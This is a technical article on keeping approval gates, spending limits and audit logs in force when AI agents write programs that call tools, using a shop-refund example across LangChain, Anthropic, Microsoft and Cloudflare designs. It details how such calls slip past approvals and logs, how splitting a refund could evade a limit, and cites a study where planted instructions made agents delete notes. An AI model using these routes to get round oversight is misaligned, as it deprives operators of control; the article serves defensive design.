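# Controlling tool calls made from inside programs that AI models write: approval gates, spending limits and audit trails

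## How calls made by a program escape the checks on direct calls

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that, for example, search a database, send an email or issue a refund. The model only produces text. Separate trusted software, called the host, holds the passwords and access keys, runs the tools and returns their results. Developers put their safeguards in the host because every request must pass through it. There, the host can ask a person for approval before sending money, limit spending and record each action.

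In many agents, the model now writes a short program that calls the tools, perhaps dozens of times, as it runs. A safeguard built for single requests may then receive only one request, to run the program.

### One call at a time

In a direct tool call, the model makes a single request to use a tool, and the host checks and executes the request before the model continues. *Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes how this works. The model emits a special marker, which has no textual equivalent, to signal a tool call. It then writes a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments (the values the tool needs, such as a city or an amount), followed by a closing marker. The software around the model then pauses it, parses the message and passes it to the agent, which invokes the tool. The result goes back into the model's input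 between another pair of markers, and the model continues writing.

An approval gate holds a call until a person, a rule or a reviewing model allows or refuses it. The gate fits easily between parsing the call and invoking the tool, because the host has the final arguments, the tool has not run, and the model is already idle. Frameworks for building agents offer the gate as a setting. LangChain has one named `interrupt_on`, and *Hyperlight CodeAct*, a documentation page for Microsoft's Agent Framework, describes an `approval_mode` on each tool that sets whether the tool runs automatically or waits for the user.

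Suppose a shop wants to compensate customers for late deliveries. Its agent has to read a list of orders, find the late ones, and call `refund` and then `email` for each. Twelve orders are late. Eleven of the refunds are $40, but a bad data field makes the seventh $900, so the job pays out $1,340 in total.

With direct calls, the model first requests the list, and all of the orders enter its context, the text it uses to produce its next output. It then makes 24 calls with side effects, meaning changes outside the agent: 12 refunds and 12 emails. The model can issue several calls in one turn, but each is still a separate message with its own arguments. One of the refunds is for $900, and even a crude rule like "ask about any refund over $100" will catch it.

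### The same job as a program

Here is roughly what the model would write instead:

```
const orders = await tools.listOrders();
const late = orders.filter(order => order.late);
for (const order of late) {
  await tools.refund({ orderId: order.id, amount: order.refundDue });
  await tools.email({ to: order.customer, template: "late-delivery" });
}
console.log(`Refunded ${late.length} orders`);
```

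The model sends this text to the host in one direct tool call, the outer call. The program then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions it can reach. *Give Your Agents an Interpreter* (Lovell, 2026) describes this process in LangChain's Deep Agents, a toolkit that runs such programs in a small embedded JavaScript engine. The model writes code and passes it to a tool named `eval`, which runs it in the engine. When the code calls a tool that the developer has exposed, the request goes to the host, which executes the real tool and passes the result back to the running program. Only the final value returns to the model. The channel between program and host is the bridge, and the requests that cross it are program-made calls, which vendors call "programmatic tool calls".

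Neither 12 nor 900 appears in the program. Both appear only at run time, when the orders arrive. The model does not see them before the program issues the refunds, because the list stays inside the sandbox and the program returns only "Refunded 12 orders". With direct calls, the model would have had to write "900" itself and might have noticed that something was wrong.

Developers accepted this because programs are faster and cheaper. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed CodeAct, in which every action an agent takes is a piece of Python. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that required several tools, comparing code with structured messages and plain text. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with text, the better of the two alternatives, and needed about two fewer turns per task with code.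 Six of the eight open-source models solved less than 5% in any format, so the evidence for code came largely from the stronger models. Wang and colleagues reported that the advantage of code grew with model capability.

The approach reached commercial tools in the autumn of 2025. In Cloudflare's *Code Mode* (2025), published on 26 September, Varda and Pai argued that models write code better than tool calls because they have read code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool calls. They gave no benchmark figures, but their second argument doesn't depend on any. When one tool's output feeds the next, a model that calls tools directly has to read the output and copy it out again.

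Willison (2025), in a blog entry of 4 November titled *Code execution with MCP*, discussed a new post of the same title from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. With direct calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process and vendors charge for) for a two-hour meeting. A program passes the transcript directly from one tool to the other. Loading only the tool descriptions a task needs, instead of all of them at the start, saves even more tokens. In Anthropic's example, it cuts usage from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

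Other vendors report smaller gains that are still large enough to explain the switch. Lovell reports up to 35% fewer tokens on some tasks in early testing. Microsoft reports more than 60% fewer tokens and roughly half the waiting time in workloads with many tool calls, and Microsoft (2026) describes a plan shrinking from five model turns to one. These are all the vendors' own numbers, and they measure token use and speed. A person or a rule used to check the individual calls that no longer appear in the conversation with the model.

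### Four ways to lose sight of a call

The most obvious gap is that approval covers the request to run the program as a whole, not each tool call inside it. Microsoft lists this among the current limitations of its Hyperlight package, which runs Python programs in a sandbox. Someone overseeing the refund program is therefore asked for approval only once, before the program has read any orders. Even if they read the code carefully, they can't know that one refund will be $900. If the developer has set the code tool to run without approval, as Microsoft's own sample does, nobody is asked at all.

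A bridge that executes tools without the usual check is worse, because the gap is easier to miss. Suppose the shop's developer has marked `refund` as requiring approval. LangChain states that in Deep Agents, program-made calls "do not go through the normal tool calling path", so the `interrupt_on` approvals do not apply to each of them. `refund` therefore waits for a person's approval when the model calls it directly, but runs without that approval when a program calls it. An optional bridge to files has a similar gap. Code that uses it can read, write and delete whatever the underlying storage allows, and neither the file permissions nor the approvals set on the ordinary file tools apply. Both bridges are off until a developer turns them on, and LangChain documents both gaps, but testing the approval gate with a direct call will not reveal that program-made calls bypass it.

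Nothing forces a framework to handle the case this way. Cloudflare's *Codemode*, an earlier version of the documentation for the company's package, also concedes that approval did not work inside programs. There, however, the package left out any tool marked `needsApproval`, so that generated code could not call it at all, and Cloudflare told developers to use such tools through direct calls. The refund program would have failed for want of a `refund` function. That is a nuisance, but it costs nobody $900. (The newer runtime can pause a program at such a call, as Cloudflare's *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* (2026) announced in June 2026.)

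Both of those losses assume that the program uses the bridge. If the sandbox contains the payment provider's access key and has an open network connection, the program can contact the provider directly. The host's rules about `refund` then don't apply, because the program never calls `refund`. According to Varda and Pai, this is the normal arrangement on most platforms, where code first gets general network access and then sends each service a key to prove that it may use it. The program doesn't have to be malicious. Ordinary software calls payment providers this way, and a model trained on such software may well do the same.

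NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a coding agent's tool call and its arguments before execution, but cannot observe or control what a separate process does once it has handed control to that process. NVIDIA's security team therefore considers limits on outgoing network connections mandatory. It also recommends injecting secrets from outside so that the agent never has them.

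Finally, the log may hold only the outer call. Vendor documentation is less explicit about this than about approvals. The closest acknowledgement is in Microsoft's overview page *CodeAct*, which recommends direct calls where side effects should stay individually visible to the model and the user. The same page praises programs for keeping the plan "compact and auditable in one code block", but that block doesn't record what happened when the program ran. An investigator with the refund program's source and its one line of output can establish that 12 orders received refunds, but would have to go to the payment provider to find out which orders they were, how much was refunded on each, and whether every payment succeeded. If a framework writes its log on the same path as its approval checks, calls through a bridge that skips that path will also go unlogged.

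### Why a sandbox is not enough

Even a good sandbox may not stop a program's calls from escaping the checks on direct calls, though vendors put a lot of work into sandboxes. Cloudflare creates a new one for every piece of code and blocks its internet access. Deep Agents runs its JavaScript engine inside WebAssembly, a format that confines code to its own region of memory. Anthropic warns that code written by an agent needs sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, but its post does not discuss approval of individual calls.

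A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, but the refund program is supposed to reach the refund tool. Even in a perfect sandbox, it would send $900 to the wrong place without breaking a rule. It calls two tools that the developer gave it, and it opens no forbidden file, contacts no forbidden address and never touches a key.

The tools that a program calls run outside the sandbox that contains the program. Microsoft explains that a tool called through its bridge runs in the host process, with access to that process's files, network and credentials. The lists of permitted folders and web domains that a developer sets for the sandbox restrict the generated code but not the tool. LangChain also distinguishes between containing the engine that runs the code and containing the capabilities that the developer has connected to it. It advises developers to treat the list of exposed tools as a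 permission boundary and to be wary of exposing any that spend money or change data.

That is sound advice, but such a list only controls whether the program may call `refund` at all, and the problem here is one call out of twelve. A cap on the number of program-made calls, which Lovell mentions among the controls in Deep Agents, can't single out the $900 refund either, since it counts as one call like any other. Deep Agents can restore the interpreter's memory to an earlier state, but LangChain notes that this does not reverse what a tool has already done in the outside world, so it would not undo the refund.

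NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing does not cover risks from inaccurate output, which it leaves to the user. A refund of the wrong amount, requested through the proper tool, is much closer to that kind of risk than to a break-in.

### Keeping the decision on the host

The simplest solution is to stop programs from calling tools with side effects. Microsoft recommends this as a rule of thumb: programs can call safe, lightweight tools through the bridge, while anything that changes the world or needs approval remains a direct tool. The shop's agent would then use a program to read and filter the orders, get back a list of 12, and make the 24 refund and email requests directly. It would still save on processing the long list of orders, but not on the refunds and emails. That seems worthwhile for 12 orders, but 1,200 orders would require 2,400 separate requests from the model, and developers wanted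 programs in the first place to handle jobs like that.

To check each call that a program makes itself, the host must keep the credentials and require every call with a side effect to go through the bridge. It must also decide whether to allow each call as it arrives, based on the call's actual arguments.

Because the credentials stay on the host, the program cannot avoid the bridge. In the design that Varda and Pai describe, the sandbox has no internet access and no keys, only objects that represent the permitted services. A call on one of these objects goes first to a supervisor on the host, which holds the access tokens and adds them to the request before sending it on. Varda and Pai correctly conclude that the model cannot write code that leaks a key, because the code never has one. The code can still leak other data, though. A program with an `email` tool can put whatever data it has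 read into an email, so the host still has to check what each call contains.

Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes such a check in the company's current runtime, which intercepts each call and applies its approval and logging rules before the connector (the host-side piece that talks to the outside service) executes the call. If a developer also gives the sandbox direct network access, the interception does not cover the program's own network requests, because they are not connector calls. The design therefore also needs isolation to block other routes out of the sandbox.

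The host should also check the actual refund amount, which appears in the request that crosses the bridge (as 40 or 900, for instance) but is only `order.refundDue` in the source code. A rule that allows refunds of up to $100 and holds anything larger would let eleven of the twelve refunds through without asking anyone. Asking a person to approve all 24 calls would cover every call, but NVIDIA warns that people who must approve actions repeatedly start approving them without reading them.

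With that rule in place, the refund program processes its first six orders without interruption, sending six customers a total of $240 and an email each. Its thirteenth call with a side effect is a $900 refund, which the host holds for approval. The program has now stopped in the middle of a loop, with five more orders to process after this one, and the person who has to decide may not be available right away. Whether or not that person approves the refund, the system needs a way to resume from that exact point without paying the first six customers again.

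## Anthropic's programmatic tool calling: each call returns to the developer's server

In Anthropic's version of this arrangement, the program pauses every time it calls one of the developer's tools, whether or not the call needs approval. Anthropic launched the feature as a beta in November 2025, and Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents its current form. Claude writes Python, the sandbox is a Linux container on Anthropic's machines, and each tool call goes back to the developer's server. That server is the host, and the bridge is Anthropic's API, the interface through which the developer's software sends requests to Claude. (The Code Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a different product.)

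### The exchange, step by step

The shop's server sends Claude the task, a list of tools and permission to run code. Claude writes the refund program, and the container starts running it. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the container has no internet access and allows no outgoing connections, so the program cannot contact the payment provider directly.

When the program calls `listOrders`, it pauses, and the API sends the shop's server a response with the stop reason `tool_use`. The server fetches the orders and returns them, and the program enters its loop. At the seventh late order, the response contains a block like this:

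```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_014",
  "name": "refund",
  "input": { "orderId": "A-1007", "amount": 900 },
  "caller": {
    "type": "code_execution_20260120",
    "tool_id": "srvtoolu_001"
  }
}
```

The server receives the actual amount, 900. The `caller` field shows that a program made the call (for a direct call, its type is `direct`). The field's `tool_id` matches the ID of the outer call, so the server can link each refund to the run that issued it.

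To let the program continue, the server sends back a `tool_result` block that repeats the call's `id`, together with the conversation so far, the same list of tools and the container's ID. The API rejects the request if the container's ID is missing. The new message may contain only tool results. The waiting Python code receives the result as text. The refund program pauses 25 times, once for the list of orders and 24 times for refunds and emails, before Claude receives the program's one line of output.

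A program can also start several calls at once. One response then carries all of them, and the server has to answer them all in one message. Developers cannot turn this off, because Anthropic does not support its `disable_parallel_tool_use` option for programmatic tool calling, so an approval gate must handle batches. Batches can help, because if the program requests all twelve refunds together, the server can calculate the $1,340 total before it pays any of them.

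### The developer has to write the gate

The server now has what it needs to make a decision, but nothing in the API makes that decision for it. *Beyond Training*, a survey of the controls that AI providers offer while their models are in use, notes that authorising tools is left to the application: *Beyond Training* (2026) records that Anthropic does not gate access to individual tools at the API. The shop would have to add something like this to its own server:

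```
def handle(call):
    if call.name == "refund" and call.input["amount"] > 100:
        if not manager_approves(call):
            return refusal(call, "A manager declined this refund.")
    return run_tool(call)
```

To refuse a call, the server can return the error result described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a `tool_result` with `is_error` set to true. Claude usually retries a request with invalid or missing parameters two or three times before giving up, so it may also retry after a refusal if the message reads like a technical fault.

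The program also has to detect the refusal, but the refund program never checks what `refund` returns. In Anthropic's example of a failed call from a program, the error is ordinary text. If a refusal arrives in that form, the program will move on to its next line and email the customer about a refund that never happened. The server should therefore also refuse to send the email for any order without a completed refund.

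The arguments that reach the gate may also be malformed. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists a `strict` setting that guarantees a tool's inputs match their declared format, but developers cannot use it with calls from code. The amount could arrive as the text "900" instead of a number, so the server has to check that it is a number before comparing it with 100.

Many shops will already have a handler for direct calls, and it will probably work for program-made calls without modification, since the block has the same type and tool name. If that handler requires a manager's approval for large refunds, it will require it for the $900 refund too. This is an advantage over Deep Agents, where program-made calls bypass the approvals set on direct ones. But if the handler executes every call it receives, the shop will pay the $900 without a manager's approval.

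Anthropic supplies a helper, described in *Tool runner (SDK)*, that runs each tool when Claude calls it and sends the result back automatically. It tells developers to write the loop that calls the tools themselves if they need human approval, custom logging or conditional execution.

Other toolkits are no stricter by default. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in 41 popular open-source applications and toolkits. None of the 16 toolkits had an approval step by default. Twelve offered an optional approval step or a hook where a developer could add one, and four offered neither. AI coding agents did the tracing, but an agent from another vendor repeated it for 20 of the 41 and agreed every time.

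Yao and colleagues also ran four of the toolkits with five inexpensive models. They asked each agent to delete one note, and in the data it read they planted an instruction to delete a second note. Where the tool itself required no confirmation, all 180 attempts to delete the second note succeeded. A handler with no gate would execute calls from programs in the same way, though the calls in this test did not come from programs.

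### Keeping refunds out of programs

A developer can also decide which tools programs may call at all. Each tool definition has an optional `allowed_callers` list. The value `direct` is the default and means that Claude calls the tool itself, while `code_execution_20260120` opens the tool to programs. A tool can have both. The shop could set:

```
listOrders   allowed_callers: ["code_execution_20260120"]
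refund       allowed_callers: ["direct"]
email        allowed_callers: ["code_execution_20260120"]
```

Relying on this setting alone would be unwise, because the current documentation says only that Claude "is guided" to call a tool in the permitted way. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) does explain that the API turns opted-in tools into Python functions, which suggests that a program would have no `refund` function to call. The developer's server can enforce the rule by refusing any refund whose `caller` type is not `direct`.

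That check should look for `direct` and treat everything else as coming from a program, because the label on program-made calls has changed. It was `code_execution_20250825` in the launch post and is now `code_execution_20260120`, even when the developer has requested the newer `code_execution_20260521`. A gate that looked only for the original label would let current program-made calls through.

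With refunds restricted to direct calls, the refund program becomes a program that only reads:

```
orders = json.loads(await listOrders({}))
for order in orders:
    if order["late"]:
        print(order["id"], order["customer"], order["refundDue"])
```

Claude receives 12 short lines and writes each refund request itself, including the one for $900. The server's $100 rule still applies. Once the refunds are complete, a second program can send the emails. The shop pays for 12 direct calls instead of 24.

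Anthropic's own advice weakly supports this. The launch post recommends letting programs call a tool if its operations can run in parallel or are safe to retry, and a refund is not safe to retry unless the server recognises duplicates. OpenAI gives more direct advice about its similar feature, in which models write JavaScript. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls by default for writes and for actions that need approval. It also tells developers to require approval in their own application before any high-impact action, whether the call is direct or comes from a program. OpenAI's sample code runs every call to a known function without asking for approval, but its two functions only look things up.

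Anthropic bars programs from calling some tools. The toolsets that operate a computer or a browser accept only direct calls, as does any tool whose input format refers to itself. Programs also cannot call tools from Anthropic's MCP connector, which contacts outside services from Anthropic's side. OpenAI does let programs call MCP tools, and its `require_approval` policy can pause the program until the developer approves the call.

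A few calls never return to the developer's server, because Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own machines. Newer versions of web search run from inside code execution by default, according to the documentation of Symfony, a web framework with a connector to Claude. Searching changes no records, but a search query can carry private data out of the sandbox without passing through a gate on the developer's server.

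### What the pauses cost and save

A program that pauses at every call still saves tokens, because the model doesn't read each result or write the next request. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that average token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a public benchmark for general assistants.

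The current documentation reports more varied results. Adding the feature to basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% and cut input tokens by 24% on two benchmarks of multistep web research, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, billed input tokens fell by about 38% and accuracy did not change. Across production traffic, requests that defined 10 to 49 tools typically saved 20 to 40%.

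But on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies, programmatic tool calling raised costs by about 8% without changing scores. Each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, so a program had little to combine.

These figures all come from Anthropic, which does not name the model used in its internal evaluations, and none of them measures runs where a person had to approve a call. They suggest that restricting refunds to direct calls would lose only part of the benefit, since the read-only program still keeps the long list of orders out of Claude's context. For a job with 1,200 late orders, though, the shop would have good reason to let the program call `refund` again.

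### About four minutes to decide

If the shop does that, its manager will have to answer quickly, because the waiting call fails inside the program with a `TimeoutError` if no result arrives within about four minutes. Anthropic's sample error message gives the limit as 270 seconds.

The container lasts far longer than the call. It expires 30 days after its creation. The platform saves its state and suspends it after about five idle minutes, and a new request restores it. Each response includes a timestamp named `expires_at`, but Anthropic warns developers not to treat it as the deadline for answering the call, because the call times out sooner.

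When a call misses its deadline, Claude receives an error and, according to Anthropic, typically retries the call. But the refund program prints nothing until it finishes, so Claude has no output showing that six customers have already been refunded. If it runs the whole program again, the shop pays them another $240. The manager may also approve the original $900 request, which no program is waiting for any more, and then approve the retry as well.

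To prevent this, the server must keep its own record of the orders it has refunded and refuse to refund any of them again. It should also withdraw an approval request once the call behind it has timed out. Batches make the problem worse. If all twelve refunds arrive together, the server cannot report the eleven small ones until someone approves or denies the large one. If it pays those eleven and then misses the deadline, the program will probably treat all twelve as failures.

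The server can avoid the deadline by immediately replying that the refund is on hold. The program then processes the other five orders, and the manager decides about the $900 later. For this to work, the tool's description must explain what "on hold" means, so that Claude writes code that skips the email for that order. The server must also store the held refund and pay it after approval, because the program will have ended by then.

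A direct refund call has no such deadline because no program is waiting for the result. The manager can answer the next morning, and the container can still restore the program's variables if Claude needs them. Cloudflare's runtime allows similarly long waits for calls made inside a program by stopping the program and replaying it after approval.

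## Cloudflare Code Mode: stopping the program and replaying it after approval

When a program in Cloudflare's Code Mode calls a tool that needs approval, the host saves the request and ends the program. The call can then wait overnight for a manager without keeping the program running. Once someone approves the call, the host runs the same code again from the first line, returning saved results for the calls the program has already made. When the program reaches the approved call again, that call runs.

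This design is new. Cloudflare (2026) released a rewrite of its package with a separate component for running code in February, and added the component that pauses and replays programs in June. At the end of August, Cloudflare still labelled Code Mode experimental and warned that changes might break existing software.

### The path of one call

Code Mode divides the work among three components. The executor runs one piece of generated code once, in a new sandbox, and keeps nothing afterwards. Connectors run on the host, hold the credentials and call outside services. The durable runtime connects the two and stores every run, call and pending approval in a small database that persists when Cloudflare unloads an idle agent from memory.

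The model sees only one tool, `codemode`, which takes a string of code. The shop's developer has to supply a connector with the three functions that the refund program uses. Following the pattern in Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime*, its central part might look like this:

```
listOrders: {
  execute: async () => shop.orders(),
},
refund: {
  requiresApproval: true,
  execute: async ({ orderId, amount }) => payments.refund(orderId, amount),
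},
email: {
  execute: async ({ to, template }) => mailer.send(to, template),
},
```

If the developer names this connector `tools`, the refund program works as written once the model wraps it in a function.

Suppose the program calls `tools.refund` with order A-1001 and an amount of 40. The call leaves the sandbox as a message to the host, where the runtime receives it before the connector does. The runtime then makes one of three decisions, which Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference* calls `execute`, `pause` and `replay`. Only `execute` invokes the connector, which sends the refund request to the payment provider.

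### Pausing and replaying

The runtime chooses between these by keeping a numbered log of the run. Each entry holds the call's sequence number, connector, method and arguments, whether it needs approval, its current state and usually its result. Cloudflare describes the procedure, which goes like this:

1. The program makes a call, and the runtime gives it the next sequence number.
2. If the call is new and needs no approval, the runtime marks it `executing` and invokes the connector. It stores the result, marks the call `applied` and returns the result to the program.
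3. If the call is new and needs approval, the runtime records it as `pending` and aborts the pass, which is Cloudflare's word for one trip through the code. The program gets no provisional answer.
4. When someone approves, the executor starts the same source code in a new sandbox, under the same execution ID.
5. Whenever the program repeats a call that the log lists as `applied`, the runtime returns the stored result without invoking the connector.
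6. When the program reaches the approved call, the runtime executes it. The code then continues to its end or to the next call that needs approval.

The model doesn't have to write code to pause the program or save its progress. It also doesn't have to act when the manager approves, because the shop's application calls `approve()` and the runtime handles everything after that.

### Twelve approvals, thirteen passes

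In the connector above, only `refund` needs approval. The refund program first fetches the orders and then requests the first refund, which ends the first pass before anyone has received money. After the manager approves, the second pass pays the first customer, sends the first email and stops at the second refund. The full job looks like this:

```
pass 1    list of orders fetched                          refund 1 waits
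pass 2    1 result replayed     refund 1, email 1 run     refund 2 waits
pass 3    3 results replayed    refund 2, email 2 run     refund 3 waits
...
pass 8    13 results replayed   refund 7, email 7 run     refund 8 waits
...
pass 13   23 results replayed   refund 12, email 12 run   program ends
```

Twelve approvals therefore take 13 passes. The host executes 25 real calls and returns 144 stored results, which is 12 squared. Replaying a result takes little work because it doesn't call an outside service, but the number of replayed results grows with the square of the number of approvals. For 1,200 late orders, it would be 1.44 million.

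Each pass also needs a new sandbox, so this design depends on sandboxes that start quickly. According to Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, a Linux container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes of memory, so developers are tempted to reuse one container for several tasks, which weakens security. The executor uses a lighter kind of sandbox, built on the technology behind Workers, Cloudflare's service for running small programs.

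The manager's time is likely to be a much tighter limit than the computer's. Each request appears only after the manager has answered the previous one, so nobody can review all twelve refunds together or see that they total $1,340. If each answer takes an hour, the job takes twelve hours. The $900 refund comes seventh, after six identical requests for $40, and by then the manager may well have stopped reading them.

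It would be better to require approval only for refunds over $100, but the approval setting in Cloudflare's examples is a yes or no for each method. Think, another Cloudflare package, includes a code tool that uses the same runtime and also accepts tools whose need for approval depends on their arguments. Cloudflare explains in the package's comments that the code tool treats any such rule as "always ask" because it can't evaluate the rule ahead of time. The runtime has the actual arguments when a call arrives, so a conditional gate looks possible in this design.

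Until Cloudflare adds one, the developer can split the tool in two. A `smallRefund` method would need no approval, and its code on the host would refuse anything over $100. A `largeRefund` method would always need approval. If the program chose between them by amount, it would pay six customers, pause at the $900 refund and finish on the second pass, after a single approval. The program could still get around the $100 limit by splitting a large refund into several small ones, and only a limit on the run's total spending would catch that.

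### What the manager approves

The shop's application can call `pending()` to list the waiting calls for one run or for all paused runs. Each entry gives the method and its arguments, so the manager sees a refund of 900 for order A-1007. The approval screen should take its details from this list. In the Think package, the model may receive a copy of a paused call with shortened arguments, but the runtime keeps the full version and uses it when the program resumes.

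However, an approval identifies only the run, because `approve()` takes only an execution ID, whereas `reject()` also takes the call's sequence number. The refund program keeps the same execution ID through all 13 passes.

Suppose the manager approves the sixth refund, for $40, and a slow connection makes the application send the approval twice. The approval doesn't identify which refund it is for. Going by the documented interface, if the second copy arrives after the run has paused at the seventh refund, for $900, it would approve that refund. The runtime ignores an approval for a run that has already finished, but this run has only paused again.

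The shop can prevent this by having the approval button send the sequence number along with the execution ID, and by checking that the number matches the pending call before it runs `approve()`. Cloudflare's sample code passes on only the execution ID.

### Refusing the seventh refund

If the manager refuses the $900, the run ends. Six customers have received an email each and a total of $240. The seventh has received neither, and the remaining five are still waiting, although nobody objected to their refunds.

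The code after a refused call never runs, so the program can't email the customer about a refund that was refused, which could happen with Anthropic's feature. But rejecting the call also can't make the program skip the refused order and carry on, even if the developer wants it to.

To help the last five customers, the model has to write another program, which starts a new run with an empty log. The runtime therefore won't replay the six refunds from the earlier run. If the new program starts over with all twelve late orders, it will request those six refunds again, and the manager may approve them. As with Anthropic's feature, the shop needs its own check against refunding an order twice, and here that check belongs in the connector.

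Rejection leaves the first six refunds in place. To undo them, the application has to call `rollback()`, which goes through the run's applied calls from last to first. The runtime runs the `revert` function for each call whose method has one, whether or not the call needed approval, and skips the other calls. If a reversal fails, the runtime continues with the rest and reports the failures at the end.

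In the setup guide, the `revert` function for creating a note deletes the note. In another example, Cloudflare requires approval for a method that saves documents and also gives it a `revert` function. These actions are easy to undo because the developer controls the storage. A refund may be harder to reverse, even if the payment provider offers a way to do it, and nobody can unsend an email.

If the shop has written a `revert` function for `refund` but not for `email`, rolling back the run would take $240 back from six customers who have each received a message announcing their refund. That may be worse than doing nothing. The developer could give `email` a `revert` function that sends a correction, but the shop would still have to explain to customers why it took the money back.

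The run's status can also mislead here, because the runtime changes it to `rolled_back` if at least one reversal succeeds. A run with only one of six refunds reversed would have the same status as a run with all six reversed. To find out which calls were reversed, someone has to check each call in the log, which marks reversed ones as `reverted`.

### Why the program must repeat itself exactly

The runtime matches each call to a log entry by position. When the program makes its fourth call on a later pass, for example, the runtime checks that the connector, method and arguments are the same as in the fourth entry. If any of these differ, it ends the run with a replay-divergence error.

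Without this check, a program could request a refund for one order and receive the stored result for another. An approval could also be applied to the wrong call. The manager agreed to pay a particular amount on a particular order, so that is the call that must run.

Most programs repeat themselves without any special effort. The refund program gets its list from `listOrders`, and the runtime returns the same list on every pass, so the loop visits the same orders in the same sequence. Trouble starts when the program uses a value that didn't come through a connector. Suppose the model had worked out for itself which orders were late:

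```
const late = orders.filter(order => order.dueAt < Date.now());
```

On Monday afternoon this line finds twelve late orders. By the time the manager approves a refund on Tuesday morning, another order may also be late. If that order comes early in the list, every refund after it moves down a place and no longer matches the log.

Random numbers cause the same problem. A model might write a program that attaches a random reference to each refund so that the payment provider can recognise duplicates. During the replay, the program would generate a different reference, so the arguments wouldn't match and the run would stop.

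Cloudflare's answer is `codemode.step()`. The program passes it a name and a small function, and the runtime logs what the function returns. On later passes it returns the logged value instead of running the function again:

```
const now = await codemode.step("now", () => Date.now());
const late = orders.filter(order => order.dueAt < now);
```

Now the program uses Monday's time on every pass.

Parallel calls can also make a replay diverge. The host numbers calls in order of arrival, and calls sent together may arrive in a different order on replay. Cloudflare tells developers to have programs make their calls one at a time if the run might pause. Programs that do this lose some of the speed of parallel code, and their calls can't be checked as a whole batch.

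The model has to follow these rules when it writes the code. If the code breaks one, the run fails at the mismatch before the wrong call goes out, which is much better than paying the wrong person. But the run may fail after several customers have already been paid, and the model may respond to the error by writing a new program that starts over. Systems that keep the program alive while it waits, such as OpenClaw and Freeact, don't need these rules because they don't replay it.

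### Old results and repeated calls

Replay also reuses old information. If the manager approves on Tuesday, the program still uses Monday's list of orders. A colleague may have refunded one of those customers by phone in the meantime, and neither the stored list nor the log of this run will show it. The connector can check the order's current state just before paying, since its code runs only when the refund happens.

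The runtime doesn't save connectors with the run, so the application has to supply them again when approval arrives. Every connector configured when the run started must still be available, even if the program never used it. If a developer removes one while a refund is waiting for approval, the run can't resume. If the developer changes the refund code in that time, the approved refund will presumably run under the new code.

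If a developer wants a read to return current data on each pass, the connector can mark the call `replay: "reexecute"`. The runtime then logs the arguments but not the result, and runs the method again on every later pass. Cloudflare recommends this only for reads that return a lot of data, use few resources and are safe to repeat. The program must also handle changes in the data. If `listOrders` were marked this way, a new late order could appear between passes and cause a divergence.

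Cloudflare doesn't allow this setting on methods that need approval, because a single approval could then trigger the same action repeatedly. In the refund program, the first refund runs on the second pass. If the runtime executed it again on each later pass, the customer would receive $40 twelve times, or $480.

The documented ban doesn't cover other methods with side effects. In the shop's connector, `email` needs no approval, so a developer could mark it for re-execution by mistake. The first customer would then receive twelve copies of the message, and the twelve customers would receive 78 copies in total. The setting is therefore safe only if developers follow the advice to use it for reads.

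Most results go into the log, where each stored value can have up to 1,000,000 characters after conversion to text. The same limit applies to arguments and to the program's source. If a value is too long, the runtime ends the run with an error, because shortening the value would give the program different data on the next pass. For a long list of orders, the connector can save the list elsewhere and return a short reference to it. Methods with side effects should also return small results, because the runtime can't measure a result until after the action has happened.

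### A crash after the refund went out

The runtime marks a call as `executing` before it invokes the connector and as `applied` after it stores the result. The host may stop between those two moments, while the request is travelling to the payment provider or the answer is coming back.

Suppose it stops during the fourth refund. The log then shows seven applied calls: the list of orders, three refunds and three emails. The eighth entry, a $40 refund with its order number, is still marked `executing`. So the investigator knows which payment is in doubt and that everything before it went through.

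The log doesn't show whether the customer got the money. The entry would be the same if the host stopped before sending the request, if the provider refused it, or if the provider paid but the host wasn't running to record the confirmation. The `executing` mark is still useful, because a log written only after each call would contain no trace of this refund, and the shop might assume that it never happened.

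If replay went ahead, the runtime would have to either send the eighth call again, which could refund the customer twice, or skip it, which could leave the customer without a refund and the program without a result. Resending would be safe if the payment provider recognised duplicates, but the runtime can't rely on every outside service to do that.

Cloudflare avoids the choice by not resuming the run. Only a paused run can resume, and this one still has the status `running`. Clicking "approve" again has no effect. Later, a maintenance call marks the run as an error and releases any resources it was using, such as a browser session.

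This is a sensible default for payments, but it also stops some runs that could have continued safely. For example, if the host fails between two calls, when every entry is marked `applied`, no call's outcome is in doubt. The run still stays at `running`, and approval won't restart it.

After a crash, someone has to ask the payment provider whether the refund went through. The connector can make this easier by sending the order number with each refund, so that the shop can search for it. Rolling back the run won't reverse the uncertain refund, because rollback covers only applied calls and this refund isn't one of them. Whoever designs a spending limit must also decide whether to count the uncertain $40 as spent.

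### How long runs and records last

A paused run doesn't expire by itself. The application has to call `expirePaused()` periodically to end runs older than 24 hours, unless the developer sets a different age. The function marks those that were paused as rejected and those that were still running as errors.

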